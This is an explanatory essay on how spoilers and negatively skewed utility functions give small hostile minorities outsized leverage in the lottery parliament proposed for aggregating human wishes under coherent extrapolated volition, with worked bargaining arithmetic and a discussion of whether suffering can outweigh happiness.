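# Spoilers and negatively skewed utility functions in bargaining over a shared future

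## What a spoiler is and what negative skew means

Bargaining theory and social choice theory both study how parties who want different things can settle on a single outcome. Bargaining theorists work out what the parties would agree to, while social choice theorists study votes, sums and other rules that turn many preferences into one decision. In the textbook cases, each party wants something for itself, such as a higher wage or a lower price. A spoiler wants others to do badly as an end in itself, not as a tactic. How much a spoiler can extract from a settlement depends on the rule in force. It can also depend on how far the other parties' worst future lies below "nothing" compared with how far their best future lies above it. Their utility functions have negative skew when the worst future is much further from "nothing" than the best one.

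The problem first came up in a discussion of what goal to give a superintelligent AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that such a machine should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who hands over box A has obeyed Fred without helping him. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this kind of help to everyone alive, which requires a way to combine billions of corrected wishes into one plan. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopaedia entry on the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone might agree that an AI should not turn them into paperclips and still disagree about pizza toppings. Yudkowsky thought that the strength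 and clarity of a wish should count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled wish of 60%. He left the exact weighing open.

A later version of CEV filled that gap with a parliament whose delegates bargain as if a single randomly drawn vote will decide the outcome. Thomas Cederborg argued in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) that these rules give enormous power to a tiny group of fanatics if they sincerely believe that everyone else deserves to suffer. Yudkowsky agreed in a note he added to the Arbital entry the same year. The terms "spoilants", for such agents, and "negative skew" are both his.

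### Utility, disagreement and mutual gain

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a consistent agent picks the act with the highest probability-weighted average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The walker puts 10 on staying dry with free hands, 5 on staying dry while carrying the umbrella, and 0 on getting wet. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever happens, and leaving it yields 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so the walker takes it. If the three numbers are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 on average and taking it yields 4, so the walker should leave it.

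So the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers give information that the ranking alone doesn't. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agent's choices. Alice's 10 and Bob's 10 therefore can't be treated as equal amounts. The preferences also don't have to be selfish. A parent may put a higher number on a child's survival than on their own, and an agent may put its highest number on a stranger's misery without being irrational under the theory.

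The disagreement point is the outcome bargainers assume will follow if they reach no agreement. John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. If they fail to agree, each goes home with what he brought, and Nash sets the utility of that outcome at zero for both. Nash's solution picks the deal with the largest product of the two gains. In this deal, Bill gives Jack everything but the box and receives the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill gains 12 on his own utility scale and Jack 5 on his.

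Suppose, though, that Jack would smash Bill's box if the talks broke down. Bill values the box at 4, so his disagreement point falls to −4 while Jack's stays at zero. The same formula now gives Bill 11.5 and Jack about 5.2, because Bill has to concede a one-in-twelve chance that Jack keeps the knife. Jack gains from this even though a broken box is of no use to him. Nash excluded such cases from his 1950 model by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. That assumption suits barter but not a dispute over who controls the whole future, where one party's plans may be the worst thing that could happen to another.

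A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. In *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* of the economics textbook CORE Econ, two farmers, Anil and Bala, can each control pests with a chemical called Toxic Tide or by gentler means. If both spray, each gets a payoff of 2, and if both use the gentler method, each gets 3, so a joint switch from spraying to the gentler method is a Pareto improvement. Moving from 2 each to an outcome where Anil gets 4 and Bala gets 1 is not a Pareto improvement, because Bala loses. "Better off" here means only that the person prefers the result. If Bala hated Anil enough to prefer a poor harvest for both to a good one for both, the joint switch would not be a Pareto improvement, even though both farmers would harvest more.

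### Four outcomes and three kinds of agent

An ordinary agent wants a good future, for itself or for everyone, and dreads a very bad one. A merely different agent wants resources for its own ends and does not care how others fare. A spoiler values the frustration or suffering of others for its own sake. In the simplest cases, most agents are ordinary and face a third party made up of either merely different agents or spoilers. Four outcomes are enough to distinguish the three kinds of agent.

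| Outcome | Ordinary agent | Merely different agent | Spoiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good future for ordinary agents | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | about 0.01 |
| All resources put to the third party's harmless use | 0 | 1 | r |
| Suffering for everyone else | −100 | 0 | 1 |

The figures of +1 and −100 come from Yudkowsky's note, where a hostile agent can produce −100 units of utility with the resources a friendly one would need to produce at most +1. The spoiler's column follows from his description of agents who want to "invert other agents' utility functions". An ordinary agent's utilities run from −100 to 1. If that scale is inverted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an outcome worth u to the ordinary agent is worth (1 − u)/101 to the spoiler. The spoiler's values are therefore 0 for the good future, 1 for universal suffering, and 1/101, or about 0.01, for nothing. The entry r departs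 from strict inversion because a spoiler may have interests besides cruelty.

Agents with different preferences can still make a deal. If both sides start from nothing, a coin toss between the good future and the third party's harmless use gives the ordinary agents and the merely different agent 0.5 each on average, so both sides gain. *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, a blog post on whether humanity has a common goal, gives the example of a pizza lover who cannot bear the thought of seafood and a seafood lover who feels the same about pizza. Neither can have a perfect world, but both could be happy enough in one where people eat what they like. True sadists are different because their central wishes directly conflict with other people's.

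No deal can benefit both the ordinary agents and a spoiler whose utility function simply inverts theirs. Any change that raises their utility lowers the spoiler's, and lotteries over outcomes do not help. Even moving from nothing to a good future, which would not harm an agent whose values merely differ, lowers the spoiler's utility from 0.01 to 0. That move is therefore not a Pareto improvement, which cannot make anyone even slightly worse off.

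A spoiler wants others to be harmed, and doesn't merely accept harm as a side effect. One commenter on the blog post describes a game in which either you get ice cream and I get stabbed, or neither happens, and neither of us cares what the other wants. Someone who chooses the ice cream is callous, but would be just as content to have it without the stabbing. A spoiler would no longer want the ice cream if nobody got stabbed. Yudkowsky's term "spoilants" is broader and includes agents whose favourite projects merely happen to be the worst thing for everybody else. A bargaining rule may well treat the two kinds of agent alike if no harmless version of the project exists. The narrower meaning is the useful one for asking what hostility adds to a mere difference in preferences.

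### The skew ratio, the spoiler share and the harmless value

The skew ratio, k, is how far the worst outcome lies below nothing for an ordinary agent, divided by how far the best outcome lies above it. In the table k is 100, so an ordinary agent values the best outcome at +1, nothing at 0 and the worst outcome at −100. The spoiler's scale is skewed the other way, with its best outcome 100 times as far above nothing as its worst is below.

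Because k compares two gaps on one person's scale, stretching or shifting the scale leaves it unchanged, and nobody has to compare Alice's units with Bob's. It also determines how much risk an agent will accept. An ordinary agent with k = 100 is indifferent between nothing for certain and a lottery with 100 chances in 101 of a good future and one chance in 101 of universal suffering. In general the break-even risk is 1/(k + 1), so an agent with k = 9 would accept a risk of up to one in ten. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *utility function*, very large utilities are claims about gambles, which a person may assert without being willing to act on them. We can therefore check a claimed k against the gambles a person would take. Someone who would accept a 5% risk of universal suffering for a 95% chance of a good future, with nothing as the alternative, has a k of at most 19, however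 bad they say universal suffering would be. Yudkowsky chose 100 to make his arithmetic vivid, which doesn't show whether real values are anywhere near that lopsided.

The spoiler share, p, is the fraction of agents who are spoilers, or of votes that spoilers hold. Yudkowsky's example sets it at 1%. For CEV, the relevant share is the one that remains after everybody has learned more and thought longer, which might be much smaller than the share of people with such hatreds today. In the 2004 paper, Fred also wants to murder Steve, and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. A deeper look shows that Fred simply hates Steve, and would be horrified by his wish if he had less hatred. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

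Cederborg's fanatics are a harder case, because their wish to see heretics punished is a moral conviction and may survive any amount of reflection. Cederborg and Chi (2024), in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, argue that among billions of people some will want to hurt others, whereas the moral theories one person finds plausible seldom call for hurting one another. The comparison matters because philosophers first devised the parliament to weigh moral theories. The argument that p is above zero is persuasive, but it gives no estimate of p, and under some rules the difference between one in a hundred and one in a million would determine the outcome.

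The harmless value, r, is how much a spoiler values using the whole future for its own peaceful projects, on a scale where a good future for everyone else is worth 0 and suffering for everyone else is worth 1. A spoiler with r = 0.5 would be indifferent between owning the future for those projects and a coin toss between the other two outcomes. The pure inverter has the lowest r. It has no peaceful projects, so its r is 1/101, the same value it gives an empty future. A spoiler with r close to 1 wants the future for its own projects almost as much as it wants everyone else to suffer.

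A deal becomes possible again as r rises. Suppose again that r = 0.5, that the agents start from nothing, and that the spoiler is offered a 2% chance of the whole future for harmless use, with a 98% chance that the ordinary agents get their good future. The ordinary agents average 0.98, and the spoiler averages 0.01, slightly more than the 0.0099 it gets from nothing. This is a Pareto improvement, and the ordinary agents give up only a 2% chance of their good future. The spoiler accepts so little because the alternative is nothing. It would ask for more if it could otherwise expect some chance of hurting everyone.

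### Threats, split votes and broken truces

A bargainer who threatens harm can look exactly like a spoiler. Yudkowsky separates the two by asking whether the harm is "a genuine preference rather than a strategic negotiating baseline". A union that threatens a strike does not want to strike. If it knew that the employer could not give way, it would have no reason to go ahead, except perhaps to make its future threats believable. A spoiler would go ahead even if it expected no concession and nobody was watching. In terms of the table, a threatener has the numbers of an ordinary or a merely different agent but behaves as though it had the spoiler's. Telling them apart in practice is difficult because a threatener gains by being mistaken for a spoiler.

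In electoral studies, "spoiler" has an older meaning that does not involve ill will. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) describes the spoiler effect as the case where a losing candidate would have won if another candidate, the spoiler, had not run. This happens easily under plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, because similar candidates split their supporters. Two candidates can even spoil each other's chances, when each would win if the other withdrew. The counting method causes the problem, and a few voting rules, including instant-runoff voting, remove it when the similar candidates are exact clones, meaning that every voter ranks them next to each other. Changing the rules in this way does not work on an agent whose aim is to make other people miserable.

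Scholars of civil war use the word "spoiler" for people who do real and deliberate damage. Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, defines spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that an emerging peace threatens their power, world view and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Most of them use violence to get security for their followers, a share of office, or the whole state, which an agent with merely different goals or a frightened ordinary one might also want. The two meanings can overlap at the extreme, where a faction aims to destroy an ethnic group and no grant of land or office would satisfy it. But even Stedman's "total spoilers", who accept no compromise, pursue total power as a means of remaking society, and a faction can be impossible to bargain with while caring little whether its enemies suffer.

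## A parliament that bargains as if one vote will be drawn by lot

The parliament that Yudkowsky borrowed for CEV began as advice to one person unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, imagined someone who gives a 10% probability to total utilitarianism (maximise the sum of everyone's happiness) and 90% to egoism (look after yourself). Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. The egoists mostly get their way, but the utilitarians can give up their influence on most questions in return for a concession on the one they think most important. The person might end up living selfishly but donating part of their income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival.

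Under an ordinary majority vote, ninety egoists would have no reason to bargain with ten utilitarians. Bostrom therefore added what he called "an extra trick". The delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so ten votes in a hundred seem to carry a 10% chance, and even a large majority can gain by winning those ten over with concessions. The parliament actually adopts whichever option gets the most votes, and the delegates never find out. This keeps the person from occasionally acting on a fringe view. A parliament with this trick is a lottery parliament. Bostrom said the metaphor seemed roughly right but left a good deal unspecified.

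### From moral theories to people

In the 2016 Arbital entry, Yudkowsky suggested the same device for combining the wishes of different people. He liked that it protected minorities with strong feelings. Most of humanity, he thought, would hardly get huge amounts of utility from hurting animals once a superintelligence existed, so a small group that strongly opposed it, such as vegans, should be able to prevent it without having to seize control of the AI.

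Yudkowsky worried that a cruel majority, perhaps 90% of people, would be content to own artificial minds as slaves even after long reflection, and would enjoy it so much that they could override the objectors even in a parliament. As a check, he sketched a yes-or-no vote on the outcome, based on the extrapolated wishes of the people who had contributed to the project. If the outcome was rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of anyone's volition that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. The original entry did not discuss a cruel minority of 1%.

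Newberry and Ord (2021) later gave the fullest account of the procedure, again for moral theories, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their example, a diner called Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her hundred delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie. Another 30 count the welfare of pigs but not of clams, 10 count the welfare of all animals, and 20 hold that eating pork is absolutely forbidden. The delegates first negotiate, and may propose new options or trade votes. Each then votes for one option as if a lottery weighted by votes will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, which few of them rank first but none strongly opposes.

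Their first claim for this method is that it resists the tyranny of the majority, since 51% of the votes no longer seems to guarantee victory. Some voting theorists defend real lotteries on similar grounds. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, look for methods that give everyone, including minorities, an equal share of effective power even when voters act strategically. A natural measure of a group's power is the chance of winning it can guarantee its favourite option, and on that measure 1% of the voters have 1% of the power.

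The other claim is that the parliament resists fanaticism. The main rival method multiplies the value each theory puts on an act by the theory's probability, then adds up the results. A theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could then dominate someone's decisions even if they thought it almost certainly false. Newberry and Ord argue that a theory can't gain influence in the parliament by treating the stakes as enormous, because its number of delegates depends only on its probability.

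Both claims have attracted people working on AI. Dale and Saad also argue for a parliamentary approach to alignment in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. But a spoiler in a lottery parliament can get far more influence than its share of the votes would suggest, as simple arithmetic shows.

### How much an ordinary agent will concede

Let a share p of the delegates represent spoilers, and let the rest represent ordinary agents who all want the same good future. An ordinary agent again puts that future at +1 and universal suffering at −k. If the talks fail, every delegate votes for its own side's favourite. An ordinary delegate who believes in the lottery then expects

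(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−k) = (1 − p) − pk = 1 − p(1 + k).

The ordinary delegates offer the spoilers a share s of the future, to use for something harmless, if everybody votes for the division. If half the future is worth half as much as the whole, an ordinary agent gets 1 − s from the deal. That beats the lottery as long as s is below p(1 + k), so **p(1 + k)** is the largest share that ordinary agents would concede. Once p reaches 1/(1 + k), they would concede everything. This is the break-even risk of universal suffering for an agent with skew ratio k, and the delegates here believe they face that risk.

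Spoilers also have a minimum share they will accept. If bargaining fails, they have a chance p of getting the outcome they value at 1, while a share s for harmless use is worth s × r to them, so they will refuse any share below p/r. A deal that benefits both sides exists only if r is greater than 1/(1 + k), which rules out a deal with the pure inverter. A spoiler with r below p would refuse even the whole future. When a deal is possible, the parliament's rules don't determine where between the two limits the parties settle. That depends on how they split the gains, so p(1 + k) is only an upper bound on what spoilers will get.

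A reviewer of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* thought the point would be clearer with a small case involving some cake and five people, one of them a sadist who likes spanking. Suppose the other four enjoy sharing the cake (+1 each) and hate being spanked (−4 each), so k is 4. Without a deal, one vote is drawn by lot, and each of the four expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, the same as having neither cake nor spanking. They would therefore give up the whole cake to be rid of the sadist's vote. If the sadist values the whole cake half as much as spanking everyone, two fifths of it would be enough to get the sadist to agree, but the four have no way to insist on that figure.

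Suppose the sadist is replaced by a glutton who wants the whole cake but has no wish to hurt anybody. If the glutton wins the lottery, the others get nothing, which they value at 0 rather than −4. Their expected utility without a deal is therefore 0.8, so they will concede at most a fifth of the cake. The glutton won't accept less than a fifth. In general, an agent that merely wants different things can extract only a share p, and k has no effect, because its victory deprives the others only of the good things they would have had.

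| Case | p | k | Ordinary agent expects without a deal | Most a spoiler can extract | Most a merely different agent can extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, one sadist or glutton | 20% | 4 | 0 | everything | 20% |
| Yudkowsky's figures | 1% | 100 | −0.01 | everything | 1% |
| The same share, less skew | 1% | 9 | 0.90 | 10% | 1% |
| One delegate in a million | 0.0001% | 100 | 0.9999 | about 0.01% | 0.0001% |

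With Yudkowsky's figures, the formula gives a concession of 101%, more than the whole future, so the ordinary agents would rather have nothing than face the lottery. The spoilers, who make up 1% of the population, could then take the whole future for their harmless projects, provided they value it at more than 1% of what they would get from hurting everyone. The formula assumes that half the future is worth half as much as the whole. If anything, this understates the concession, because people who care more about the first half of the resources than the second would give up more than p(1 + k) to avoid the same risk.

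The argument about fanaticism goes wrong here because the value of a spoiler's vote depends on how much the other agents dread what it wants. Newberry and Ord are right that a delegate gains nothing by exaggerating its own stakes. A spoiler that doubled every number in its own utility function would leave the formula unchanged, because k comes from the other agents' utility functions. Newberry and Ord count it as an advantage that everyone has a reason to offer concessions until the lottery "contains no ballots they would strongly want to avoid being drawn". People most want to avoid the spoilers' ballots, so the same incentive increases the concessions needed to remove them.

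Kira's dinner already has a mild version of the problem. The 40 delegates who favour pork pie bear no grudge against the other 60, but most of the 60 find it appalling, so the 40 can demand concessions in return for giving it up. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg writes that a hostile moral theory would dominate Bostrom's parliament as well, though few people would believe in one. The pork pie example suggests that a theory can gain leverage without hostility if it happens to recommend what the others most abhor.

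### Cederborg's heretics

In Cederborg's 2023 thought experiment, which leaves out the harmless projects, a tiny number of fanatics want everyone else punished as heretics. Cederborg assumes that the designers of CEV succeed at everything technical, so each person has a delegate who represents them perfectly. The delegates vote once, on which successor AI to build.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge a defect in a parliament that votes on questions one at a time. Suppose a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The parliament could cycle through the options without settling on one, or make a series of decisions that every delegate likes less than some other series. Putting everything into one vote avoids this defect, but it also makes the whole future depend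 on a single bargain.

The fanatics most want the maximum punishment, the worst thing a superintelligence can devise for each heretic. But they would give up a small chance of it for a large chance of some lesser punishment. Their delegates announce that they will vote for the maximum punishment unless most of the heretics' delegates join them in voting for the lesser one. The heretics' delegates believe that one vote will be drawn by lot, so they compare a small chance of the maximum punishment with a near-certainty of the lesser one. If the maximum is bad enough, they agree.

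The only limit on the lesser punishment is that the maximum punishment must be far worse. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg gives an example in which the AI creates, for every heretic, 10<sup>15</sup> minds that the heretic will care about as much as possible, and subjects each mind to the worst treatment the heretic can comprehend for 10<sup>15</sup> subjective years. The heretics' delegates would still accept this if the AI could devise something far worse.

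If the fanatics are 1% of the population and k is 1,000,000, a heretic's delegate expects 0.99 − 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about −9,999, without a deal. It will therefore accept any guaranteed outcome slightly better than that, even one almost ten thousand times as bad as the good future is good. On a scale from 0 for the maximum punishment to 1 for the good future, −9,999 scores 0.99, which is what Cederborg means by saying that the procedure classes the heretics as nearly indifferent between the lesser punishment and the future they want.

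−9,999 is the worst outcome the heretics would accept, and the agreed outcome might be milder. Pure inverters would gain nothing from any deal, so this deal only works with fanatics who care more about everyone being punished than about the punishment being as severe as possible. They might also settle for less. The example also needs an outcome a million times as bad as the best future is good, which may not be possible.

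### A vote that the spoilers would lose

The heretics in this example have 99% of the votes. If their delegates had refused every offer and voted for the good future, it would have won 99 to 1, and the heretics would have had +1 for certain. The fanatics could not have passed the maximum punishment, because no lottery takes place. They have leverage only because the delegates falsely believe that a lottery might decide the outcome.

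In a real lottery, the concession would make sense as insurance against a 1% chance of disaster. The parliament never draws a vote by lot, so that danger is absent, but delegates still make the concession. Bostrom's trick was meant to avoid the drawbacks of randomising, and it probably does when moral theories disagree only moderately. But when spoilers are present, it can make a bad future certain where a good one would otherwise have been certain.

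The deception also fits CEV poorly. Newberry and Ord remark that members of a real parliament would see through it, at least over time, but that imaginary delegates can be assumed not to know. According to the Arbital entry, CEV is based on what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, and the AI knows how it will count the votes. Its designers would have to give the delegates almost unlimited knowledge but hide the counting method from them, because knowing it would let the heretics refuse.

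Because the delegates bargain for one procedure and the AI applies another, the result can also depend on details the delegates don't care about. For example, spoilers with p = 1% and r = 0.5 will settle for 2% of the future. The parties could all vote for a single plan that gives the spoilers 2% of all resources. Or 2% of the delegates could vote for the spoilers' harmless project while 98% vote for the good future. Delegates who value resources in proportion to their amount consider the two arrangements equally good, but under the second, the good future wins the real count and the spoilers get nothing. Delegates who prefer a sure 98% of the resources to a 98% chance of everything would choose the single plan, so the difference in procedure offers little protection against spoilers.

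The same accident can instead favour the spoilers. Ordinary agents may have a hundred slightly different favourites, all nearly as good as one another. Because they expect one vote to be drawn by lot, they see little point in agreeing on a single favourite, as an early reader of Bostrom's proposal pointed out. If 99% of the votes split evenly among a hundred good futures, each gets 0.99%, and spoilers with the remaining 1% win by all voting for the same future.

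Cederborg has also described a version in which the fanatics divide the heretics. Half of the heretics are willing to convert and half are not. The fanatics offer to spare the converts if they vote for a plan that punishes only the others. The willing heretics' delegates accept because they see this as the way to escape the maximum punishment. If fanatics are 1% of the population, the plan now has 50.5% of the votes and passes in the real count as well, even though the willing heretics would have voted against it without the fanatics' pressure. The unwilling heretics would presumably make a counter-offer, and the rules don't determine where the bidding would end.

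### Yudkowsky's note of 2023

In the note he added to the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky traced the problem to the random-dictator baseline, a disagreement point in which one agent, drawn by lot, decides everything. This baseline gives spoilers "an outsized and potentially fatal amount of power" when most other agents have negatively skewed utility functions. He considered this more than enough reason not to start negotiations from it. He thought that anyone who could not reliably see the point, "potentially including Eliezer", was not smart enough to implement CEV, and that CEV was probably a bad thing for humans of present intelligence to attempt anyway.

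Newberry and Ord rejected the name "Random Dictator" for their voting method because it suggests that one voter gets their way entirely. In their parliament, delegates bargain first, and the winning vote may well be for a compromise. That describes the voting fairly, but Yudkowsky's label is still correct for the starting point of the bargaining, since each delegate expects that without a deal a random voter will get everything they want.

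Cederborg writes on the forum profile ThomasCederborg that nobody noticed the problem for over a decade, and takes this as a sign that such proposals are hard to analyse. Fourteen years passed between Bostrom's post and Cederborg's, but for the first seven the parliament was a proposal for weighing moral theories, where the flaw does much less damage. The flaw went unnoticed in CEV itself for about seven years, which is still a long time for an error that a few lines of algebra can expose.

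Dropping the lottery would not be a good fix. The delegates of a narrow majority would again have no reason to bargain with anyone, which is the problem Bostrom's trick was meant to solve.

### Are fanatics too rare, or too curable, to matter?

One objection is that very few people would really want everyone else to suffer for ever, so their votes would count for little. The formula partly supports this. If k is 100, spoilers can extract about 10% of the future when they are one in a thousand of the population, and about 0.01% when they are one in a million. A single spoiler among eight billion people could claim 101 times an equal share, which is roughly one part in 80 million and too little for anyone else to notice. To take everything, that person would need k to be about eight billion.

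Cederborg replies that the parliament favours malice whatever the population believes. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives the example of Bill, who thinks everyone else deserves to suffer. The worse the harm Bill wants to inflict, the more he can ask for in return for dropping it. Under the formula, a harm a tenth as bad as the good future is good gives him at most 1.1 times his proportional share, while one a hundred times as bad gives him up to 101 times. Whoever wants the worst for others gets the largest bonus, even in a population with no religious fanatics.

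I think both sides are right, but about different things. Cederborg has shown that the procedure rewards the wrong people, which is a good reason to reject it when other procedures are available. Whether those people could ruin the future depends on both p and k. Their rarity protects well against this if k is in the hundreds, but hardly at all if an AI could make k arbitrarily large.

The other objection is that reflection would remove the fanatics' wish to punish heretics before their delegates entered the parliament, much as Yudkowsky expected it to remove Fred's wish to murder Steve. Cederborg argues that this wish may be especially stable because the conviction behind it is simple. It doesn't rest on a calculation or a factual claim that more knowledge could overturn.

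Cederborg has pointed out that if every person has a veto, reflection must cure practically everyone, since one holdout among billions is enough. This matters much less in a lottery parliament, where the holdouts' leverage is proportional to their number. Ten holdouts among eight billion people would need k to be around 800 million before they could take everything.

A more troubling reply is that reflection might create spoilers. Cederborg imagines two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who are indistinguishable in any ordinary political conversation. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff mainly wants people to have the correct morality, and assumes that they would if they were better informed. Extrapolation then shows Jeff that many people would still eat meat even when fully informed and after long thought. He concludes that they are wicked and should be punished. The parliament gives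 one Jeff more power than a large number of Todds, although Yudkowsky had hoped it would protect people like Todd. Counting the people who express such hatred today would miss Jeff, because he doesn't yet know that he will want anyone punished.

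## Whether resources can do more harm than good

The most that spoilers can extract from a lottery parliament, p(1 + k), depends heavily on whether k is closer to 1 or to Yudkowsky's illustrative 100. Anyone defending the larger figure would have to show that the same matter and energy can do about a hundred times as much harm as good, and specify the baseline from which harm and good are measured.

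### Worse than what?

Because a utility function has no natural zero, a skew ratio means nothing until someone names the outcome to measure from. Measured from nothing, an ordinary agent whose utilities run from −100 to +1 has a k of 100. Now measure from a future in which humanity lives comfortably on Earth and never spreads further, and suppose the agent puts that at 0.5. The best outcome lies only 0.5 above this reference and the worst lies 100.5 below it, so k is 201. Measured from a miserable future at −10, k is about 8. The agent's preferences are the same in all three cases. In general,

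1 + k = (best − worst) / (best − reference),

so k rises as the reference outcome gets better.

The parliament should measure ordinary agents' losses against what they would have left if the spoilers used everything for their harmless projects. If those projects would leave Earth alone, giving up 1% of the future lowers ordinary agents' utility by half as much as it otherwise would, so they would give up twice as much to remove the same danger. When spoilers are one in a thousand, the most they would give up rises from 10.1% to 20.2% of the future, and their loss of utility is 0.101 in both cases.

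*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-ideal future, assigns human extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. It values other futures by comparing them to gambles between these two, so a future is worth 0.3 if it is as good as a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction. This is close to measuring from "nothing", but animals might outlive us, and the essay mentions that aliens might settle our part of the universe if we don't. Someone who expects those aliens to be cruel should rate extinction lower than someone who expects no aliens.

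The same difficulty arises within a single mind. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, which presents a debate between the two sides, describes a simple learning agent whose rewards range from 0 to 1. If a reward of 0.5 is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, a reward of 0.7 offsets one of 0.3, and the agent's worst pain is as strong as its greatest pleasure. If the neutral point is 0.9 instead, the worst pain is nine times as strong as the greatest pleasure, but the agent behaves exactly the same. Its choices would reveal a neutral point only if it could also choose to stop existing.

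### Evolved pain and engineered pleasure

The usual argument for a large k starts with animals. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, grants that a deadly injury may be more painful than an orgasm is pleasant, because an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains from one mating.

Evolution may also have favored limits on pleasure. If a learning agent trained with rewards mistakenly gets a very high reward for a useless act, it will seek out that act and may do nothing else. It usually loses little by avoiding a harmless act whose reward was mistakenly set too low. Evolution therefore had to prevent pleasures that were both easy to get and lasting, which might be why people get bored and grow used to good fortune. There was much less pressure to limit pain, since an animal keeps away from fire whether burns hurt badly or unbearably.

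In *The asymmetrical contributions of pleasure and pain to animal welfare*, Shriver (2014) used neuroscience to argue that pleasure and pain are different types of experience rather than opposite ends of one scale, and that they contribute very differently to well-being. If that is right, an exchange rate between them would have to come from what people prefer, because measuring the intensity of each won't give one.

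Shulman thinks the evidence from animals has little bearing on designed minds. Animals evolved to feel pleasure in the amounts that made them reproduce, while a designer could turn it up to the maximum. He calls matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and its painful counterpart "dolorium". By default, he expects the two to be equally efficient. Intense experience may require memory, conscious reflection and links to decision-making, but those requirements would apply to both pleasure and pain.

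Human experience may give a poor idea of that maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Dostoevsky, who wrote that a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy brought were worth ten years of life. They suspect he was exaggerating, but his brain was much like anyone else's, and nobody knows what a very different mind could feel.

Gwern, a reader, objected to Shulman that far more arrangements of matter are deadly than healthy, so pleasure might need more order, and hence more energy, than pain. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to injury, a disordered state, and that a designer need not copy that link. Gwern then pointed out that some minds care about the outside world and have accurate information about it. Such a mind gets what it wants only when the world actually is the way it wants, and most of the worlds anyone would want are hard to arrange.

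Gwern's second point matters more for bargaining than for the original discussion of pleasure and pain as such, because the skew ratio measures preferences between futures. An ordinary agent may not want the galaxy filled with blissful computer hardware, in which case efficient hedonium wouldn't bring it closer to the +1 end of its scale. *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk* (an s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale) discusses the idea that the best things are a complicated mixture of friendship, meaning, love and beauty, while the worst may be simple. A spoiler doesn't need to make hell varied or meaningful. On the other hand, Shulman suspects that people who had felt both extremes would be less negatively skewed than people are now. The delegates in CEV are supposed to be that well informed, so extrapolation could lower k.

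Other critics doubt that there is any positive pleasure for a designer to increase. Knutsson (2017), in a reply to Shulman, examines the claims about efficiency and symmetry but does not dispute that someone could make beings with stronger pleasures and pains than ours. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* considers the view that people act mainly to get rid of bothersome needs. If so, there may be no pleasure beyond being perfectly content, much as some Epicureans held that the absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. An agent who took this view might think the best possible future is no better than an empty one. The gap between the two would then be zero, so k would have no finite value.

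Shulman's argument is a good reason not to infer a large k directly from the way animals suffer. It is weaker evidence that k is 1, because it rests mostly on the lack of a known reason for a difference. The philosopher Timmerman thinks that whether welfare is symmetrical around the neutral point is largely an empirical question, and would not be surprised to learn that it isn't. Nobody can measure this yet, because nobody has made hedonium or dolorium. Even with perfect symmetry (k = 1), spoilers could extract up to 2p, twice what an agent whose values were merely different could.

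### What people say they would trade

People may also give suffering more weight than equally intense happiness. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola and colleagues (2022) asked participants, including workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, how many happy people it takes to outweigh a given number of unhappy ones. On average, participants wanted about 1.5 to 3 times as many happy people as unhappy ones, depending on how strong the feelings were. They wanted more when the happiness was very mild and the suffering extreme, but still judged a population good on balance if 82% of it was mildly happy and 18% was in extreme misery, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1. They gave similar answers about the mix of happiness and unhappiness in a single life.

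By the same reasoning, someone with a k of 100 would need just over 99% of the population to be happy before calling it good on balance.

The survey may understate the skew at very large scales. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that, in one part of the study with participants from the United States, population size affected people's judgments more when the population was miserable than when it was happy. The ratio someone gives for a small group may therefore be too low for the population of a galaxy.

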